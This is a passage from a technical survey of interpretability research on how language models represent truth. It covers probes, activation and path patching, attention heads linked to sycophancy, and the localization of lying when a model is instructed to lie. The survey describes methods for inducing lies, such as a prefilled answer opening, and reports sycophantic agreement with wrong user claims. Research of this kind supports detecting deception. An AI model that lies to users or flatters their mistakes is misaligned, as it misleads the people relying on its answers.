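Even within one model, the layer at which probes can detect truth depends on the type of statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the model's state at the full stop. For city statements, the probes were almost perfect from layer 4 of 32. For equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52.", the AUC was still about 0.65 at layer 12.

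Testing only plain city statements would make truth seem readable about ten layers too early. In layers 4 to 10, the probes that succeeded on these statements classified almost every negated statement the wrong way round, with an AUC near 0. They had apparently learned something like whether the city and the country belong together, and when they do, the negated statement is false. In layer 7, a direction that reverses with negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, while a general direction that works for both kinds of statement accounted for about 10%. The two were equal in layer 12, at about 33% each, and the general direction was ahead by layer 16.

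Poulis and colleagues also found that the truth direction depends on where in the prompt it is measured. When they added the question "Is the following correct?" before a city statement and "Answer:" after it, the direction at the final colon was almost at right angles to the one at the full stop of a bare statement. Replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference. When they kept the question but removed the word "Answer", so that the prompt ended with the statement, the direction was very similar to that of the bare statement. The model thus seems to represent truth differently at the end of a statement than where it prepares an answer. This fits the separation between groups (b) and (c) in Llama-2-13B, although Poulis and colleagues used only probes.

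#### Why the effective layers can be different

The layer where a probe works best does not show where a state affects the verdict. A probe can still decode whether the statement is true from the state at the full stop after later positions have copied that information, so the best layer for a probe can come after the last layer where patching that state changes the verdict.

Llama-3.1-8B is the best model for comparing patching with probing, because it has results from both. Du and colleagues used their patching maps to choose layer 12 for learning the truth direction and layers 8 to 12 for shifting states along it. Probes did best at layer 14 on TruthfulQA and layer 17 on FEVER. In Mistral-7B, Du and colleagues used layers 8 to 13, while probes on a Mistral model did best at layer 16 on TruthfulQA and layer 15 on FEVER. In both families, the layers chosen from patching come before those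 where probes do best. The comparison is rough, because the datasets differ and Du and colleagues don't report exactly where the patching effects begin and end.

The patching layers are also at fairly similar relative depths across models. Layer 15 of Llama-2-13B, which Marks and Tegmark chose as the last in group (b), and layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B are both at about 38% of model depth. Layer 13 of Mistral-7B is at 41%. With only three models, this similarity could easily be a coincidence.

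Poulis and colleagues also found that at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, the general truth direction is only as strong as the direction that reverses under negation. If later positions have copied most of the information they use by that layer, they may have copied a mixture of whether the statement is true and a simpler signal of whether the city and country match.

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found a similar gap for emotion. It compared the layers where probes best read emotion in three multimodal models with the layers where adding an emotion direction most changed the output. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes did best in the last of the 28 layers, and the two measures met the paper's predefined criteria for a dissociation. Across the three models, the best layer for probes ranged from 29% of the depth to the end. A high probe score in a layer is therefore a poor guide to whether an intervention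 will work there.

Tiwari and colleagues start from probes that peak around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. These probes predict the answer the model was instructed to give, which can be a lie, so their depths aren't directly comparable with those for truth, even though they look similar.

### The patching maps side by side

The table below contains only results from patching true and false statements. A dash means the papers give no value. The layers listed are those where patching the end of the statement had a clear effect.

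| Model | Statements | Positions with a strong effect | Layers | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | City, translation | Full stop among them | – | 1 each |
| Llama-2-13B | City | City, country, full stop, colon | Up to 15 of 40 | 1 |
| Llama-2-13B | Translation | Full stop among them | 8 to 14 of 40 (2023 version) | 1 |
| Llama-2-70B | City | Full stop among them | – | 1 |
| Llama-2-70B | Translation | Full stop not among them | – | 1 |
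| Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | Cities | Subject, object, last prompt token | – | 238, 229 |
| Same two models | Negated cities | Same | – | 215, 218 |
| Same two models | "Larger than" | Same | – | 406, 389 |
| Same two models | "Smaller than" | Same | – | 487, 249 |
| Same two models | Translations | Same | – | 25, 11 |
| Same two models | Negated translations | Same, except in Mistral's SFT version | – | 33, 15 |
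| Same two models | Mixed facts | Changed tokens, last prompt token | – | 55, 37 |
| Gemma, Qwen | – | – | – | – |

Some rows are much more reliable than others because they use more pairs. The Llama-2 maps show every position on an unaltered scale, but each appears to use only one pair. The newer maps average over up to 487 pairs but hide moderate effects. Translations are the one kind of statement for which Llama-2-70B behaved differently, but the evidence for them is weak in both sets of maps because they have at most 25 pairs, among the fewest of any kind.

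The empty row for Gemma and Qwen matters because probes can read truth at the full stop in both families. Chauhan and colleagues found that patching a full stop had almost no effect in their fine-tuned Gemma-2 on a task about short rules. Truth may therefore be readable at the full stop in Gemma while the model's verdict depends on activations elsewhere. A patching map for true and false city statements could test this directly.

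## Which attention heads carry the difference between true and false

Researchers also patch single attention heads to find which components make the hidden state at the end of "The city of Chicago is in Canada." differ from the state for a true statement. A map of hidden states can't show this. They patch attention heads because only attention moves information between positions. This work includes Gemma and Qwen, the two model families missing from the maps of hidden states.

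### Patching a single head

The procedure is the same as for hidden states, except that the patch replaces only one head's output. The change in the verdict score gives that head's recovery. Most heads have almost no effect, so researchers need a rule for which ones count. Zhang and Nanda counted a head on the task with two names if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

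A patch to a single head has to be made before the output projection, the matrix that combines the separate outputs of a layer's heads into one vector. The layer then adds this vector to the residual stream. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches heads before the projection because their contributions are mixed afterwards. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that made the change after the projection. It set a slice of the mixed vector to zero, which removed a little of every head's contribution. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 Small, the importance scores from this code had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

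### Finding what a head acts through

Patching a head measures its total effect, which includes everything that later heads and MLPs do with its output. Path patching isolates the effect along one route. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studied the task with two names, describes path patching with a sender, the head under study, and a receiver, the component it may act through. For the Chicago statement, the sender could be a head that writes to the full stop, and the receiver a later head that attends from the colon to the full stop. The paper's steps would then be as follows.

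1. Run the model on the true and the false statement, and store the output of every head.
2. Run the false statement again with the sender's output from the true statement, while holding every other head at its output from the false statement. Store the input that now reaches the receiver.
3. Run the false statement once more without these restrictions, replacing only the receiver's input with the one from step 2.
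4. Record the change in the verdict score.

Holding the other heads fixed prevents the sender from affecting the receiver through a third head. The MLPs are not held fixed, so the effect can still pass through them. If the receiver is the final state from which the model computes its answer, the result is the sender's direct effect on the answer. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) starts with the heads that have the largest direct effects, looks for the heads that influence those, and continues backwards. For the Chicago statement, this kind of search would start at the colon and should eventually reach the city.

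The number of possible routes limits the method. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with 8 heads each, which makes about 20,800 pairs of heads in different layers. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, which makes about 13 million such pairs.

### A cheaper ranking

Even patching heads one at a time is expensive in a large model. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, puts the cost at more than 50 GPU-hours for each model with 32 billion parameters or more, and ranks heads by a quantity called the write-norm instead:

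w = ‖W_O (v_true − v_false)‖

Here v_true and v_false are the head's average outputs over many true and many false statements, before the output projection. W_O is the head's part of that projection, and the double bars mean the length of the resulting vector. Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, and a head added (0.5, 0.1) to it on average after true statements and (0.2, 0.5) after false ones. The difference is (0.3, −0.4), so w is 0.5. Scoring every head in the model takes only one ordinary run per statement.

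The write-norm measures how large a difference a head writes, but not whether later layers use it. A head can score highly by writing in a direction that doesn't affect the answer, a weakness probes share. Pandey also measured the write-norm only at the last token of the prompt, where the model answers. The score therefore leaves out a head's work at earlier tokens, such as combining the city and the country at the full stop, and the ranking favours heads that bring information to the last token. In the Llama-2-13B map, these heads write to group (c) and may read from group (b).

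Pandey compared the write-norm with the measured effects of patching single heads in three models. The correlations were 0.41 to 0.47 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.53 to 0.61 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.56 to 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. Correlations of this size mean the write-norm accounts for only about 17% to 37% of the variation in patching effects, though Pandey takes them as validation. Pandey reports no such comparison for the larger models.

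Attribution patching, which estimates patching effects from gradients, can also misrank individual heads. Zhang and Wang found rank correlations between these estimates and actual patching effects of 0.35 to 0.72, depending on the model and task. They used Kendall's measure, which tends to give lower values than the one Pandey used. On the two-name task in GPT-2, the head with the seventh-largest actual effect ranked 27th in the estimates. Either ranking can help researchers decide which heads to patch, but a high rank alone is weak evidence that the model uses a head.

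### The same heads in twelve models

Pandey ranked the attention heads of twelve open-weight models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In some prompts, the model had to judge whether a statement was true or false, and the statement gave either the right or the wrong answer to a trivia question. Pandey calls this contrast "factual lying", although the model isn't lying. In other prompts, a user answered a different trivia question and asked "Am I correct?" A model that agrees with a wrong answer is being sycophantic.

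Pandey compared the top √N heads for each kind of prompt, where N is the number of heads in the model. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same for both kinds of prompt. In Llama-3.3-70B, a later version of one of the twelve models, 51 of the top 72 were the same. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%, whereas only about one head would overlap by chance. When Pandey replaced the true/false prompts with a task that didn't involve correctness, the overlap in Gemma-2-2B fell from 13 heads to 5, so the shared heads aren't simply those active on every task.

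Real patching supports this result less well in Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model where Pandey tried it. The top-15 rankings by patching shared 10 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B, where the write-norm rankings had shared 21 of 32. Chance would give fewer than one, so even 3 is more than a coincidence. For models above 8 billion parameters, the claim that the heads are the same depends on the write-norm.

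#### Very large ratios

Pandey then used path patching to check whether the shared heads affect the answer. Pandey measured the average share of the gap between the two runs that a route from a shared head closes, and divided it by the same average for routes from other heads. For true and false statements, this restoration ratio was 355 in Gemma-2-2B (95% confidence interval 270 to 463) and 1,732 in Llama-3.3-70B (1,417 to 2,194). The Llama figure covers only direct effects on the answer, because tracing routes between heads would have taken too much computing.

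These ratios don't show how much of the verdict the shared heads carry. If each shared head closed 1% of the gap and each of the others 0.001%, the ratio would be 1,000, but most of the gap might still be open. The ratio also depends heavily on its tiny denominator. For the same heads in Llama-3.3-70B, it was only 6 when the prompts told the model to lie. The total effect is more informative. Inserting all 51 shared heads closed about 13% of the gap in this model, apparently on the prompts with a user's opinion. That is a lot for 1% of the heads, but most of the gap remained open.

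Heads that write large vectors could affect the answer simply because of their size. As a control, Pandey chose other heads with output weights as large as those of the shared heads, and compared how far each group shifted the logit difference. (Pandey describes the intervention as patching in one place and as zeroing in another.)

| Model | Shared heads | Heads with equally large weights | Random heads |
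|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 | +0.22 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.31 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 | −0.15 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | +0.99 | −0.56 | – |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +8.47 | +2.98 | +0.73 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.60 | +0.17 | +0.03 |

The shared heads clearly stand out in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.3-70B, the two models with the ratios above. In Mistral-7B their effect is only about 1.5 times that of the matched heads, so much of it could come from the size of their weights. In Qwen3-8B the shift is in the opposite direction.

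### More agreement, unchanged accuracy

When Pandey set the 13 shared heads of Gemma-2-2B to zero, the model agreed with users' wrong answers 81% of the time, up from 28%. Its accuracy on true and false statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the model needs these heads to avoid agreeing with a user's error, but not to classify a statement as true or false. This would mean that other components compute whether a statement is true and the heads then pass on the result.

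Accuracy can reveal damage to a model only if it starts high enough to fall. The true/false prompts allow two answers, so a model that guesses, or always answers "True", gets about 50% right. Gemma-2-2B started 19 points above chance and lost none. Qwen2.5-32B started 18.5 points above chance and lost one, going from 68.5% to 67.5%. Pandey also cites Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy was 50% before and after, but a model already at chance would score 50% whether or not the heads mattered. Qwen3-8B's low score probably comes from the prompt, since the base version of the model judged Laubrock's negated statements perfectly. Huang demonstrates the same problem with GPT-2 Small, which got none of its arithmetic problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy.

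The positions that the shared heads attend to also suggest that these heads pass on a result. In Gemma-2-2B, the top shared heads attend to punctuation, the words "Am" and "correct", and the special tokens that mark chat turns. Their attention is much the same whether the user is right or wrong, so the difference must already be present in the information they copy from those positions. We would expect this if the model evaluates a claim earlier and stores the result at closing tokens.

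It doesn't explain why accuracy stayed the same, though. To answer "True" or "False", the model also has to move its verdict to the last position, so losing the heads that carry it should do some harm. Other heads may carry the verdict when the prompt asks for a plain judgement. Or the shared heads may contribute to both tasks in a way that accuracy doesn't show.

Unchanged accuracy after zeroing the heads doesn't rule out a substantial role for them in judging statements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the verdict score without a user's opinion is +2 for true statements and −2 for false ones, and that zeroing the heads halves it. The scores become +1 and −1, so every answer stays the same. Now suppose that a user's opinion adds 1.5 in favour of agreement. With the heads intact, a wrong claim gets −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, and the model disagrees. With the signal halved, it gets −1 + 1.5 = +0.5,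 and the model agrees. Zeroing the heads would then make the model agree with every mistaken user without changing its answers to plain true/false questions. Comparing the verdict scores before and after zeroing would settle whether the heads have such a role. Huang recommends log probabilities over accuracy for the same reason.

Zeroing the heads might also just make Gemma-2-2B more inclined to say yes. The rise to 81% was measured only on wrong opinions, so it could mean that the model no longer detects errors or that it agrees with everybody. The direction that the shared heads write along fits either explanation, since one end favours words like "neither" and "none" and the other favours "yes" and "agreed". Zeroing the shared heads doesn't increase agreement in every model. In Qwen3-8B, which had agreed with every wrong opinion, it lowered agreement by 61 points.

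### Why removing heads can fail to show their importance

Pandey also tested whether the shared heads are sufficient and necessary in larger models. To test sufficiency, Pandey inserted the heads' outputs from a run with a correct claim into a run with a wrong one. To test necessity, Pandey replaced the heads' outputs with an average. The percentages are the sizes of these effects.

| Model | Inserting shared heads | Inserting random heads | Removing shared heads | Removing random heads |
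|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 19.4% | 1.0% | 12.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.1% | 0.7% | −5.2% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.2% | −3.4% | −20.1% | −3.4% |

In Mistral-7B, inserting the heads and removing them both had the expected effect. In the two 70-billion-parameter models, inserting the heads worked, but removing them did not do the expected damage.

Part of the difference may come from the method. A head's average output lies about halfway between its typical outputs for true and false claims, so replacing its output with the average should have roughly half the effect of a full patch, even if no other head compensates. This can't explain the negative values. Pandey reports a p-value of 1.0 for both, which suggests the test could detect only an effect in the expected direction. The −20.1% in Llama-3.3-70B may therefore be a real effect in the opposite direction.

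Pandey gives two reasons for the failures. First, the 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B are only 1.1% of its heads, and others can perform the same function. Second, Llama-3.3-70B already agreed with wrong opinions only 3.5% of the time, which left little room for change. The second reason is unconvincing because removing the heads should make agreement more common, as it did in Gemma-2-2B, and a rate of 3.5% has plenty of room to rise. It rose by 27 points when Pandey removed the sycophancy direction from the residual stream. That intervention erases a signal whichever head wrote it, so the increase fits the idea that many heads write the same information.

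#### Redundancy and self-repair

A model can make up for a missing attention head in two ways. One is redundancy, in which several heads do the same work all the time, so the others continue when one is removed. Redundancy also appears in the recall of facts. The other is self-repair, in which later components change what they do because an earlier one has failed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that removing one attention layer made another compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and could teach it to cope with such losses. According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), self-repair of single heads occurs across model sizes and families, though it is rarely complete.

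Removing attention heads can give misleading results, as the two-name task shows. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three of the heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 Small lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

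Backups are hard to find because they do little until something else fails. Gong and colleagues therefore measure the effect of ablating each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the known heads, and rank heads by how much the effect grows:

growth = effect with the known heads removed − effect in the intact model

A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is. Ranking heads by this score identified the eight backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the original three rather than to damage in general. The same test could show whether other heads take over when the 57 shared heads of Llama-3.1-70B are removed.

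#### Repair may get weaker in larger models

It would be easy to assume that the largest models repair themselves best. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found the opposite on the two-name task, using six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They split the damage from removing heads into parts that add up exactly:

harm = lost contribution − weaker suppression − backup response − normalisation

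"Suppression" refers to later heads that normally lower the score of the name the model is about to give. When the heads that retrieve the name fail, these later heads have less to suppress, so they lower the answer's score by less. The backup response is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and the last term accounts for the final rescaling of the residual stream.

Gupta and colleagues compared the models after the same loss of 0.5 logits. The smallest model recovered about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost, while the largest was still down 0.38. One reason is that the suppressing heads removed about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and only 0.2 in the largest, so relaxing that suppression could restore much less. Backups also compensated for less of the loss in the larger models.

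If this trend continues to 70 billion parameters and applies to truth as well, self-repair is unlikely to explain Pandey's negative results. Redundancy could still explain them, since it doesn't require the model to respond to damage. But the trend comes from models of at most 12 billion parameters retrieving names, not judging claims, so it is only a reason to measure both. Splitting the harm from removing the 57 heads of Llama-3.1-70B in the same way would show whether the model lost little without them or lost a lot and recovered it.

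### Patching several heads together

If heads can replace each other, testing them one by one will miss some. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) measured how often this happens in models that answer questions about images, when the image conflicts with what the model has learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, silencing 21 heads together flipped many answers, and for 85.5% of these, silencing any single head was not enough. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

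Some heads also matter mainly in combination. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) analyzed ten heads in GPT-2 and found three that had almost no detectable effect when patched alone but contributed in pairs. One of them, head 11 in layer 4, ranked seventh in Zhang and Wang's patching results, so whether patching detects a head's effect depends on how researchers set up the test.

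Trying every combination is impossible in practice. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, turn the search into a gradual one by giving every component a number m between 0 and 1:

patched value = (1 − m) × its own value + m × its value from the other prompt

At m = 0 the component runs normally, and at m = 1 the patch replaces it completely. Gradient descent adjusts all the m values together to maximize the effect, while a penalty limits how many components are patched and pushes each m towards 0 or 1.

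They tested joint selection on gender bias, patching heads' attention weights, and compared it with taking the heads that have the largest single effects. In GPT-2 XL, the two methods were almost equal when they selected 10% of the heads (0.159 and 0.155 on the researchers' scale of bias). At 40%, joint selection reached 0.212 and the single-effect method 0.188. A greedy search, which adds the best remaining head at each step, did slightly better than joint selection in the smaller models, but it took almost six hours in GPT-2 Medium, where joint selection took under two minutes. Single effects may therefore be enough for choosing a handful of heads, but it's less clear that the individually strongest heads form the strongest group when the set is as large as Pandey's in the 70-billion-parameter models.

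*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selects sets of attention heads by the effects of removing them and of patching them in both directions. This should help with redundancy, because a set that passes only the insertion test isn't selected. In Pythia-410M, removing a set chosen with artificial yes/no problems also lowered accuracy on a task in ordinary language, more than removing random sets of the same size from the same layers did.

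### Heads that probes select

Many methods for making models more truthful choose heads differently, by training a probe on each head's output and keeping the heads whose probes are most accurate. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (Choi, Choi et al., 2026) used this approach to score heads by how well their outputs distinguish answers that are faithful to a given text or image from made-up ones. Faithfulness to a source is a different property from the truth of a statement about the world.

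Choi and colleagues' head scores were stable within a model family. Scores for a language model and versions of it adapted to images had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.98, or 0.51 to 0.64 when the researchers used different data for the two. For Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, which come from different families, the correlation was at most 0.08. The researchers infer that independently trained models don't share truthful heads. But the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 5 of one model has no reason to correspond to head 5 of another. The correlation would probably be near zero even if both models had the same number of truthful heads doing the same job. The stability within families is more informative, but it shows only that the information stays in the same heads, not that the model uses it there.

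Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, instead selected heads by their expected effect on the output. They studied whether a model would answer a mathematics problem correctly. For each head, they found the direction that separates its outputs before correct answers from those before wrong ones. They then calculated how strongly a shift along this direction would make the model favor the words that correct answers tend to begin with, and shifted the eight heads with the highest scores. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of difficult problems.

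| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 42.4% | 55.2% |
| Shifting heads chosen by probe accuracy | 23.6% | 30.6% |
| Shifting heads chosen by effect on the output | 45.2% | 77.8% |

Choosing heads by probe accuracy badly hurt performance here, but on easier problems it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 66.8% to 73.8%. The two methods also compute and scale the shift differently, so the damage can't be attributed entirely to the choice of heads. A better-controlled comparison showed that the choice does matter, at least for this purpose. It kept the direction and strength of the shift the same but replaced the eight chosen heads with random ones from the same layers. Llama-3.1-8B reached 45.0% accuracy with the chosen heads and 41.1% with the random ones, barely above that comparison's baseline of 40.8%.

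Selecting heads by their direct effect on the output is biased towards heads close to the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, all eight selected heads were in the last layer, and they worked largely by making the model begin with "To", as in "To find the total", and so start a short derivation. Intervening on these heads is a good way to change the answer, but the model could hardly work out so late whether the answer is right. Patching can find heads in much earlier layers because it includes a head's effects through all later layers. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) patched one head at a time between prompts that asked for honesty and prompts that asked for lies, and found that the few heads with a large effect were in the middle layers.

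## Patching between honest and lying instructions

Patching between an honest and a lying prompt differs from patching between a true and a false statement because both runs contain the same statement, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada.", and only the instruction changes. The source run might begin with a request for truthful answers and the receiving run with a request for wrong ones. The model's representation of whether Chicago is in Canada should be much the same in both runs, so copying it should not change the answer. A patch can change the answer only if the copied state encodes the instruction, or an answer that already takes the instruction into account.

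Some notation makes the difference clearer. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let i be +1 for an instruction to be honest and −1 for an instruction to lie. A model that follows its instructions gives the answer

a = t × i

where +1 stands for TRUE and −1 for FALSE. A state that holds only one of these three quantities has a predictable effect in each experiment.

| What the state holds | Patch from a true to a false statement | Patch from an honest to a lying prompt |
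|---|---|---|
| Truth of the statement (t) | Changes the answer | No effect |
| Instruction (i) | No effect | Changes the answer |
| Answer to give (a) | Changes the answer | Changes the answer |

The second kind of patch therefore locates where the model turns its assessment into an answer. The instruction usually comes first in the prompt, so attention can carry it to every later position. In principle, a model could combine the instruction with the statement as early as the country name and never store the statement's truth value separately.

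### Five layers of Llama-2-70b-chat

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) carried out the first study of this kind in *Localizing Lying in Llama*. They needed statements the model could judge correctly, since otherwise a wrong answer might come from ignorance. They took an existing dataset on six topics and kept only the statements that Llama-2-7b-chat judged correctly with a probability above 0.85. They then gave these statements to the larger Llama-2-70b-chat, which has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each.

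Getting the model to lie consistently was difficult because, when told to lie, it favoured "False" as its first word. It tended to put filler such as "That's simple!" before "True". Campbell and colleagues solved this by starting the model's answer with "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely", so that the next token had to be the verdict. The best lying prompts then brought accuracy below 5%. A model that does this much worse than chance must be using information about which statements are true.

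Campbell and colleagues trained probes on the output of each head at the last position under either the honest or the lying prompt, then tested them under the other. In the early-middle layers, a fair number of probes transferred well, with up to 90% accuracy. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many probes fell to as low as 10%, which means they labelled most true statements false and most false ones true. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the lying model first estimates whether the statement is true and then negates the estimate around layers 19 to 23.

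The inversion by itself is ambiguous, because "this statement is true" and "the answer should be True" have the same label in the honest runs, and a probe may learn either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how much this matters, using a game in which a model should report a secret bit correctly to an ally and wrongly to a rival. In the final layer of a Gemma-2-9B model trained on this game, probes fitted on the ally trials had an average AUC of 0.006 on the rival trials. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial read the true bit perfectly from the same states. The late probes in Llama-2 may likewise have read the coming answer, while the truth remained readable in another direction. The successful transfer in earlier layers is better evidence, because a probe that read the coming answer would have failed there too.

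Campbell and colleagues copied the outputs of all attention heads in five neighbouring layers from the honest run into the lying run, at the last 25 positions. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 63%. This locates the effect more precisely than patching whole hidden states would, because it copies only what attention added in those five layers. These layers also come long before the model writes its answer. Attention below layer 40 contributed almost nothing directly to the difference between "True" and "False", and layers 45 to 75 contributed most of it.

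To find out which of the 320 heads in the five layers mattered, they left out each head in turn and patched the rest, using 50 statements about scientific facts. Leaving out a head lowered accuracy for only 46 of them. When they patched just these 46, 0.9% of the model's heads, accuracy on the full set of scientific facts reached 83%, compared with 64% when they patched all 320. Patching some of the other heads had evidently lowered accuracy.

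With 50 statements, one changed answer moves accuracy by two percentage points, so a head could be included because of a single borderline case. The search also misses heads that can replace one another. Campbell and colleagues don't report a comparison with 46 other heads from the same layers, though later studies of this kind include such a comparison.

### How well the 46 heads transfer

The heads were selected using one topic and one pair of prompts, so the results on other topics are a fairer test. The table below shows the percentage of correct answers. The fifth column gives the share of the gap between the honest and lying runs that the patch closed, and the last column shows the reverse experiment, which copies outputs from the lying run into the honest run.

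| Topic | Honest | Lying | Lying, patched | Gap closed | Honest, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 96.2 | 4.4 | 83.0 | 86% | 19.5 |
| Cities | 83.9 | 4.5 | 68.8 | 81% | 48.2 |
| Companies | 98.4 | 3.1 | 72.1 | 72% | 9.3 |
| Animals | 89.9 | 5.1 | 63.5 | 69% | 13.1 |
| Chemical elements | 64.8 | 15.1 | 46.0 | 62% | 40.0 |
| Inventions | 81.1 | 19.7 | 40.2 | 33% | 35.4 |

On chemical elements and inventions, the patched model still gave more wrong answers than right ones. Much of the shortfall on elements arises because the honest run itself was right only 64.8% of the time. The patch failed more clearly on inventions, where it closed only a third of the fairly wide accuracy gap between the honest and lying runs.

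The wording of the prompt mattered at least as much as the topic. With a different lying prompt and a longer prewritten opening, patching the same 46 heads raised accuracy to between 89% and 99% on every topic, close to the honest run. With the original opening and a prompt that asked for answers "in an inaccurate manner", the patched model got only 30% to 53% right. With a prompt that asked for deceptive answers, patching the heads' honest outputs into the lying run restored most correct answers, but patching their lying outputs into the honest run had little effect, and accuracy stayed between 63% and 95%.

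Campbell and colleagues also varied how many positions they patched, counting back from the end of the prompt.

| Positions patched | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 8.8 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 70.4 | 81.1 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Cities | 12.5 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 65.2 | 67.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| Companies | 3.1 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 43.4 | 71.3 | 72.1 | 73.6 |

Patching the last position alone did very little, so the heads have most of their effect at earlier positions, and later layers pass the result on. Extending the patch from 5 to 10 positions added nothing, but extending it from 10 to 15 doubled accuracy on scientific facts. In Llama-2's usual chat format, the prewritten opening takes up about 12 tokens, and the marker that closes the user's turn comes just before it. If the researchers used that format, the positions that added nothing held filler words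 ("an easy one"), and the large gain came from the boundary between the user's turn and the model's. Extending the patch to 20 positions would then take in the end of the statement. This added 28 points for companies but under 3 for cities, so for some topics the instruction seems to affect even the model's states at the end of the statement.

### Chat-template tokens as working space

*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) later found that much the same boundary is important in a newer model. The study mainly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was told to lie and then asked questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?" Between the question and the answer, the chat format inserts a few template tokens that end the user's turn and introduce the assistant's. These tokens are the same in every conversation and contain nothing about Australia or lying.

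When the researchers applied the model's decoder head to intermediate layers, possible answers appeared at these positions. At the question mark, the late layers strongly favoured "Canberra", the correct answer. At a later template token, the candidates were wrong answers such as "Sydney" and "Perth", and at the last token the model predicted "Melbourne". In the final layer, each template token still predicted the next piece of the template. Candidate answers also appeared early when the model answered truthfully, so this isn't specific to lying.

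Huan and colleagues then disabled parts of the computation, averaging over 200 examples. A second language model scored how convincingly the first one lied.

- Zeroing the MLP outputs at the template tokens, five layers at a time, weakened lying throughout layers 1 to 15, and the model often went back to the truth.
- Preventing the template tokens from attending to the subject of the question ("Australia") did the most damage at about layer 10.
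- Preventing them from attending to the words that asked for a lie did the most damage at layers 11 and 12.
- Zeroing the attention output at the last token did the most damage at about layer 13.

The researchers conclude that the template tokens serve as a scratchpad, where the model combines the subject with the intention to lie before the result reaches the last token. The final intervention is weaker evidence for this than the others because it cuts the last token off from the whole prompt. In a replication with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they blocked only the route from the template tokens to the last token and found a similar pattern. Lying in that model depended on later layers, roughly 13 to 23 of 28.

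The control runs applied the same interventions to a model told to answer truthfully. Zeroing the MLPs made little difference, apart from a dip in measured accuracy near layer 2, where the automatic scoring rejected correct answers because of their phrasing. Zeroing attention at the template tokens also had little effect. Honest answers therefore don't depend on these components in the way lies do.

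The control is too limited to support Huan and colleagues' conclusion that models use the template tokens as a scratchpad only when lying. A lie has to combine a recalled fact with an instruction, while an honest answer to a simple question needs only the fact. Asking for the capital's name in French, or for the capital of a neighbouring country, would also require combining the two, so the template tokens might matter just as much. Models similarly store summaries at commas and full stops, but here the stored material includes what to do with the information.

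### Assessing a statement and reporting on it

Several groups have studied Llama-3.1-8B, so their results can be compared. The first row of the table comes from patching between true and false statements, and the other rows come from comparing honest prompts with lying ones.

| Evidence in Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Layers |
|---|---|
| Layers that Du and colleagues chose from their patching maps to shift the truth direction | 8 to 12 |
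| Truth directions for honest and lying prompts begin to diverge (Yang and colleagues) | about 9 |
| Template tokens take in the subject, then the intention to lie (Huan and colleagues) | 10, then 11 to 12 |
| Last token reads the result (Huan and colleagues) | about 13 |
| Single heads with the largest effect on lying (Yang and colleagues) | 13 to 15 |

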